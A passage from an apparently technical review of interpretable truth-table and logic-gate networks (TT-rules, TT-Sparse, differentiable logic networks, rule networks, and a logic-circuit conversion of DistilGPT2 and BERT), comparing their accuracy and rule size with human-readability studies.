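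Two details make TT-rules look better than it should. On Compas, Benamira and colleagues kept the model with the best test accuracy. They also list a size of 12,090 for a decision tree with 78 rules, or 155 per rule. A tree with 78 leaves has only 155 nodes in total, and no path through it can contain more than 77 tests. They apparently counted the whole tree once for every rule, so the published advantage over decision trees is unreliable.

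The two largest datasets had more than 20,000 gene measurements per sample. TT-rules produced 1,064 rules for one and 9,472 for the other, which is too many for a person to read. On the second, it scored 83.48%, compared with 83.33% for a linear model. A breast cancer model in Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin's *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) had only 24 rules. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged 0.986. Logistic regression reached 0.985, so we can learn little from this dataset about what the tables add.

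Reading the rules was useful for one small model of the Adult data. One rule led Benamira and colleagues to expect that the model, trained on US data, would do badly in South America. They also raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6% by editing the rules and adding one by hand.

### Length is not the same as understanding

The TT-rules experiments measured accuracy, the number of rules and their total size. Benamira and colleagues call the rules of their small Adult model easily understandable, but they did not test this with anyone.

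Experiments with people suggest that total size is a crude measure of how hard rules are to understand, and that two sets of rules of the same size may differ considerably in difficulty. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules as ORs of ANDs about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter whether it was correct. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) found that almost any added complexity lengthened response times, but that extra lines and new concepts mattered much more than repetition.

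A rule may not be the best way to present a small table. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and others in which people judging credit applications were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of classifier.

### Newer evidence from TT-Sparse

*TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) reports the largest recent test, on 28 datasets. All three authors are affiliated with a company that uses the method commercially. Each unit learns which few columns to read, so the order of the columns no longer matters. It compares a weighted sum of these inputs with a threshold. Enumerating the possible inputs gives the unit's truth table, which the Quine–McCluskey procedure turns into a DNF rule. A final weighted sum combines the rules with the original features.

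A threshold unit cannot compute parity. With six inputs, its DNF needs at most 20 terms, where parity would need 32. The trained units were much simpler than that, as these averages over all the datasets show:

| Inputs | Most terms possible | Terms | Conditions | Terms with don't-cares | Conditions with don't-cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
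| 6 | 20 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 |

However, Soegeng and colleagues, like NullaNet, treat every row missing from the training data as a don't-care, although some of these rows may appear in new data. The 7.1 conditions for six inputs are therefore guaranteed to match the unit only on combinations that occurred in training, while the 19.2 conditions match it on every combination.

Soegeng and colleagues also tried units with a small network inside, which can represent every table. The threshold units did better on 24 of 27 datasets. On tasks with two classes, the more flexible units made the models 43 conditions longer on average. For this kind of data, restricting units to simple tables seems to help both accuracy and readability.

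#### Comparison with GL and directly learned tables

The following results are for four two-class datasets and include tables learned directly with the finite-difference method of Bacellar and colleagues. Each cell gives the AUC and the total number of conditions. Single features and the constant in the final sum count as one condition each.

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | GL | Directly learned tables |
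|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 0.730, 9 | 0.724, 38 | 0.663, 1,358 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.821, 14 | 0.780, 87 | 0.719, 588 |
| California house prices | 0.931, 62 | 0.921, 108 | 0.796, 572 |
| Bank customers | 0.910, 112 | 0.893, 38 | 0.848, 533 |

TT-Sparse is more accurate than GL on all four and shorter on three, whereas GL had a clear advantage over TT-rules in 2023. However, TT-Sparse was tuned over 45 combinations of settings and GL over only three.

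The directly learned tables have by far the longest rules and the lowest scores. One reason may be that their rows are independent, while a threshold unit can produce only regular tables. But the two methods also choose their connections differently, and TT-Sparse removes unimportant connections after training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training route.

Some tasks seem to need more than short rules. On positions from the board game jungle chess, TT-Sparse reached an AUC of 0.892 with 262 conditions, while TabM, a neural network without readable rules, reached 0.997.

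#### How long is too long?

Soegeng and colleagues take 50 conditions as the limit of what people can understand, citing research by Lage and others. By that standard, only 8 of the 28 models in their main results are readable. The others have shorter versions, but these are less accurate.

Their complexity count also leaves out the weights. A model that sorts iris flowers into three species has a complexity of only 7. It contains one rule, "petal length at least 5.76 or petal width at least 1.87", along with four single measurements and a constant. To calculate a prediction by hand, a reader must combine these using 13 different weights and constants. Soegeng and colleagues did not test whether people can do this or can predict the model's answer without the arithmetic.

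## Whether a whole network of tables can be read

Researchers who call a network of tables interpretable may be making any of three claims:

- We know exactly what each unit computes.
- Each unit's rule is short.
- A person can follow how the network reaches a decision.

In a network of tables, each table specifies exactly what its unit computes, however large the network is. TT-Sparse showed that whether the units' rules are short depends on the kind of unit and how it is trained. But even a network of short rules may be impossible to follow, because its decisions depend on how the rules combine.

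### Substituting one rule into another

Suppose a network predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, and three units in its first layer have these rules:

- P: over 75 and lives alone, or had a fall in the past year.
- Q: smokes and has high blood pressure, or has diabetes.
- R: takes more than five medicines and has missed an appointment, or has no family doctor.

A unit in the second layer outputs 1 if P, Q and R are all 1. The four rules have three conditions each, 12 in total.

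To state the decision in terms of the patient alone, we have to substitute the first-layer rules into the second-layer rule. P, Q and R can each be true in two ways, so the combined rule has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 terms. The shortest is "had a fall, has diabetes and has no family doctor", and the longest has six conditions. The eight terms have 36 conditions in total, and no shorter DNF gives the same outputs. If six such units fed the second layer instead of three, the separate rules would have 24 conditions and the combined rule 576.

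Substitution can also shorten a rule when units share inputs. If one unit computes "A or B" and another computes "A or not B", a third unit that takes the AND of their outputs computes "A". Someone who studied the first two units separately could easily miss this.

Keeping the layers separate avoids the growth, but it helps a reader only if the intermediate bits mean something to them. A doctor might think of P as "frail" and could then read the second-layer rule without going back to P's conditions. However, ordinary training does not favour bits that people have names for. "Over 75 and has diabetes, or does not smoke" is as short as P and has no obvious name. A doctor would learn almost nothing from a second-layer rule about three such bits, even though the rule is exact and short.

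### Small networks that a person can trace

The most convincing examples of readable networks have few units and named inputs. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) train networks of two-input gates on data such as medical records. They learn the gates, the connections and the thresholds that turn measurements into bits. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) add distillation, which trains the gate network to match both the correct labels and the outputs of an ordinary neural network.

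One of Suh and Jha's networks classifies people as healthy or diseased from four of the 12 features in a hepatitis C dataset. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, is 93.63%. For one diseased patient, the network produced eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Suh and Jha traced the active gates back from "disease" and found conditions on three liver enzymes: ALP above 40.62, AST at most 55.09 and GGT at most 36.22 units per litre.

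Anyone can check this trace by hand, but it does not fully explain the decision. Doctors usually see high AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, so many healthy people would meet all three conditions. If those people also get eight votes for "disease", the decision must depend on the votes for "healthy", which the trace leaves out. A better explanation would identify the "healthy" votes that this patient lacked.

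#### Circuits for cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update by the same rule, based on each cell's own state and its neighbours' states, so a single circuit describes the whole grid. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) trains such circuits as gate mixtures with fixed connections, then rounds each mixture by argmax.

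One circuit had to turn a random grid of 16 by 16 cells into a checkerboard within 20 steps. It used 22 gates, not counting those that only copy an input. After Miotti and colleagues removed the gates that did not affect the output, five remained. The circuit also worked on a larger grid and repaired damaged areas.

A reader can easily work out any cell's next state from the five gates. But when Miotti and colleagues ran the circuit, they saw the pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right. This is not obvious from the gates because it results from many cells applying the rule many times.

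Another circuit learned Conway's Game of Life. In this automaton, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive now and exactly two are. The training data contained all 512 combinations of a cell and its neighbours, and the circuit learned every one correctly. The same function has very different sizes in different forms:

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
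| Words | One sentence |
| Truth table | 512 rows, of which 140 output 1 |
| Shortest DNF | 84 terms with 672 conditions |
| Learned circuit | 336 gates, not counting copies |
| Circuit built by hand from standard adders | 28 gates |

The sentence is short because it uses the idea of counting. The hand-built circuit also counts the neighbours, so someone who knows how adders work could recognise its parts. The learned circuit is 12 times as large, although automatic simplification might shrink it.

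Another circuit, with 577 gates, grew the outline of a lizard, and one with 465 gates grew a grid of coloured stripes. Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuit size increases with the complexity of the pattern. The Game of Life fits this poorly, since it has a simple rule but a large circuit. The amount of memory per cell also differed between the pattern experiments, from 8 bits for the checkerboard to 128 for the lizard, which may have affected the number of gates.

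#### Rule networks without hidden concepts

A network can avoid unnamed intermediate bits by having only one layer of rules. Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use a layer of AND units that read the original inputs and their negations, followed by a single OR. The whole network is therefore one DNF. They train it by integer programming, which searches for the best whole-number values under a set of linear constraints, and they minimise

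errors + α · √(n/m) · (number of conditions)

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of inputs and α = 0.06. With 1,000 examples and 40 inputs, each condition costs as much as 0.3 errors. A term with four conditions then has to correct at least two errors to be worth including.

The method averaged 98.97% across nine datasets, compared with 97.31% for decision trees, and matched or beat all four competing methods on each dataset. Six of the datasets come from games or artificial rules, where an exact short rule is more likely to exist than in medical data. Pammer and colleagues do not report how long the learned rules were, so we cannot tell how readable they are.

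The search also becomes slow on large datasets. On the Adult income data, with more than 48,000 people and 130 binary inputs, it reached only 80.28% after two hours when started from scratch. Starting from RIPPER's rules raised this to 85.17%. Pammer and colleagues plan to extend the method to several layers of ANDs and ORs, which would bring back unnamed intermediate bits.

### A logic circuit in place of an attention network

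The most ambitious attempt at a readable circuit is *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, from November 2026. It converts two language models, DistilGPT2 (six blocks) and BERT (12 blocks), after training them to recognise four emotions in tweets. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each block, several attention heads determine how much each token uses information from the others.

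In the finished circuit, a tweet passes through these steps:

1. A table gives each token one of a limited number of states.
2. For each head, the circuit converts the states to short codes and looks up a score for each pair of tokens in small tables. Each token then selects the tokens whose scores are close to the best.
3. Yes-or-no predicates describe the selection, such as "head 8 selects a token in state a".
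4. Rules about these predicates give each token its state for the next block, where steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After the last block, each true predicate adds or subtracts votes for the four emotions.

The rules in step 4 come from tables of the combinations that occur in the training data. Suppose three predicates produce these four rows:

| p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
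| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since p and q always switch together, the method merges them into one predicate. The remaining table has two inputs and gives the rule "p and not r". If p and q differ in a new tweet, the training data give no basis for choosing between them. For large tables, the minimiser also ignores patterns with too little support in the data, so a rule might not match every recorded row.

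#### Tracing one tweet

The worked example is the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The DistilGPT2 circuit chooses sadness, 1,909 votes ahead of joy. Of the 2,475 predicates that can vote, 73 are true for this tweet, and these are the three strongest:

| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state a | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b | +94 | −53 |
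| Head 8 selects a token in state a | +82 | −58 |

The token in state a is the last part of the emoji. It got this state from a rule with five conditions in the block before:

- Head 8 selects a token in the state of "cry", which "miss" and pieces of "depression" and "anxiety" can also have.
- Head 11 selects a token in that state too.
- Head 10 selects the emoji itself.
- Some head selects a token with the code that "exhausted" shares with "feel" and "miss".
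- Head 4 selects no token in a certain other state.

The circuit thus interprets the emoji partly through "cry" and "exhausted", a connection that a simple count of words cannot represent.

The three predicates account for 471 of the 1,909 votes between sadness and joy, about a quarter. The other 70 true predicates and a constant for each emotion supply the rest. The trace also covers only the last two of the six blocks. The four earlier blocks determine the state of "cry", and the researchers interpret that state by looking at which words have it. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on examples and can't be derived from the last two blocks.

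#### Accuracy, agreement and size

The paper also tests a version in which learned rules replace the scores in step 2, so that every step before the voting is a rule. It compares both versions with a model that only counts word pieces. Accuracy and agreement with the original network are in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, original | 74.7 | 100 | |
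| Circuit with scores | 66.5 | 69.5 | 240,439 |
| Circuit with rules only | 57.4 | 59.7 | 124,172 |
| Word-piece counts | 64.0 | 65.3 | |
| BERT, original | 77.8 | 100 | |
| Circuit with scores | 70.0 | 71.1 | 476,916 |
| Circuit with rules only | 63.7 | 64.2 | 245,135 |
| Word-piece counts | 64.0 | 65.0 | |

The circuits with scores choose a different emotion from the original network for about three tweets in ten. A trace through a circuit therefore explains the circuit's answer but may not explain the original network's, even when the two agree.

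The researchers fitted the circuits only on tweets that the original network had classified correctly, so that the circuits would not learn its mistakes. This restriction does not seem to explain the low agreement, because fitting the DistilGPT2 circuit on all the training tweets lowered its agreement from 69.2% to 67.9% in one run.

The circuits with scores capture more of the original networks than word counts do. On 2,000 tweets from other tasks, the DistilGPT2 circuit agreed with its original network 62.1% of the time, and the word-count model did so 42.8% of the time. The rules-only circuits are no more accurate than counting word pieces, although they should be the easiest to read.

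Size is the other difficulty. The larger DistilGPT2 circuit has almost 5,000 times as many conditions as the 50 that Soegeng and colleagues consider readable. The circuit's count also leaves out the table that assigns the first states, which takes up most of the circuit's memory.

Converting only part of the network hurts performance less. In one run, DistilGPT2 with its last one to three blocks converted scored 75.2–75.7%, slightly above the original, and its predictions matched the original's on 82–91% of tweets. But the rules then describe only the end of the computation, and their inputs still come from an ordinary network.

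### What makes large networks hard to read

One obstacle to reading a whole network is the number of tables, which is 6.39 million in a 20-layer *ResoLUT* network. Other obstacles remain even if every table has a short rule.

Many networks choose a class by counting votes. A majority of 15 votes has a DNF with 6,435 terms of eight conditions each, one for every set of eight votes. People can understand a majority without this formula, but they can't point to one rule as the reason for a decision. With ten classes and 100 final units per class, hundreds of votes may contribute to a result that no single vote could change.

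Random wiring can make a short rule meaningless. In a network that takes photographs as input, a gate might combine the red value of a pixel in the top left corner with the blue value of one at the bottom right. The gate's rule is exact, but it need not correspond to any object or part of one. Later gates combine outputs that are just as unrelated.

Connections with several bits cause a different problem. If two ordinary binary digits encode a value from 0 to 3, the upper digit is 1 when the value is at least 2, but the lower digit is 1 when the value is 1 or 3. A condition on the lower digit therefore does not describe a range. A thermometer code would avoid this but would need more bits.

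Networks with different tables can also compute the same function. We can invert the output of any hidden unit and swap the matching rows in the tables that take it as input, without changing the network's output. With 1,000 hidden units, this alone gives 2^1000 equivalent networks. Inverting a unit's output hardly changes how we would interpret the unit, but combining inputs in a different order does change the interpretation. A network can compute "A and B and C" by first combining A with B or by first combining B with C, so finding a unit for "A and B" does not show that this combination matters to the task.

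A unit's rule may contain conditions that don't affect the network's output. Suppose P computes "A and B", and the only unit that reads it computes "P and A". Replacing P's rule with "B" changes P's table but not the network's output. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* removes some of this excess by working backward from the output and keeping only the distinctions that later blocks use.

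### What experiments with people suggest

Some of the rule sets that Lage and colleagues tested contained intermediate concepts, each an OR of ANDs like the rule of a table unit. A concept was either defined on its own line and referred to by name in other rules, or spelled out in full each time a rule used it. Participants answered about 8 seconds faster with the spelled-out version in one setting and 13 seconds faster in another. In the group's earlier experiments, described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, the difference was 12 to 15 seconds.

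Each additional concept added about 6 seconds, while each additional line added about 1 second in a separate experiment on length. Substitution may therefore help people read small rules, even though it makes the rules longer. These rule sets had at most five intermediate concepts, so the result may not hold for a combined rule with hundreds of conditions.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when they had to decide whether changing one fact would alter the result than when they only had to predict the result. Someone who wants to correct a model has to answer the harder kind of question.

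Lage and colleagues review earlier research that gives some support to named concepts. Schmid and others found in 2016 that intermediate concepts people can recognise sometimes help them apply rules faster. In a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people predicted the output of a house-price model less accurately when its explanation was longer.

No experiment appears to have had people use a table network's rules to predict its answers or correct its mistakes. The closest example is the TT-rules model that Benamira and colleagues improved by editing its rules, but they had developed the method themselves. The hepatitis and tweet traces also come from the researchers who built those networks, so these examples do not show whether a doctor or an auditor could produce or use such a trace.

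### Whether the training route matters for reading

Researchers have measured the size of trained networks far more often than how well people understand them. Yue and Jha compared their networks, which learn their connections, with gate networks that have fixed connections and with decision trees. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy and the number of values needed to store the model:

| Dataset | Decision tree | Gates, fixed connections | Gates, learned connections |
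|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 85.6%, 6 | 83.0%, 872 | 88.0%, 99 |
| Hepatitis C | 90.7%, 21 | 86.8%, 475 | 91.1%, 127 |
| Compas | 63.7%, 8 | 67.1%, 414 | 67.6%, 136 |
| Mushrooms | 97.6%, 18 | 100%, 766 | 100%, about 1,300 |
| Letters | 39.7%, 101 | 42.2%, about 1,400 | 69.1%, about 1,300 |

The networks with learned connections were smaller than those with fixed connections on 19 of 20 datasets. Decision trees were smaller still on every dataset, but always less accurate than the networks with learned connections.

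The two kinds of gate network differ in more than their learned connections. Yue and Jha also train the input thresholds, and a threshold that moves outside the range of the data turns its bit into a constant, which effectively removes that input. In their tests, networks with fixed thresholds were larger and less accurate. Their design also feeds the input bits into the intermediate layers, so a late gate can receive a named condition such as "AST at most 55" directly.

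Distillation sometimes makes these networks much smaller. The hepatitis network with the 8-to-7 vote needs 22 operations per prediction, while the undistilled version needs 161 and is slightly less accurate. But that network was distilled only while its gates were learning, and this method reduced the number of operations on just 12 of the 20 datasets. The search for good settings can affect size more than distillation does. On a pancreatic cancer dataset, Suh and Jha's undistilled network needed 3,043 operations, while the same kind of network averaged 59 in Yue and Jha's earlier experiments.

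The routes have been only partly compared. Enumerated tables gave smaller circuits than directly learned tables in BitLogic and shorter rules in the TT-Sparse experiments, but neither comparison measured how easily people could follow a decision through the network.

Choosing a route is usually not enough to give a network meaningful inputs. The formulas of Barbiero and colleagues are readable because their inputs are named concepts. For photographs, a separate network must first recognise these concepts in the pixels. The formula shows how the concepts lead to a bird species, but not why that network classified the bird's wing as black.
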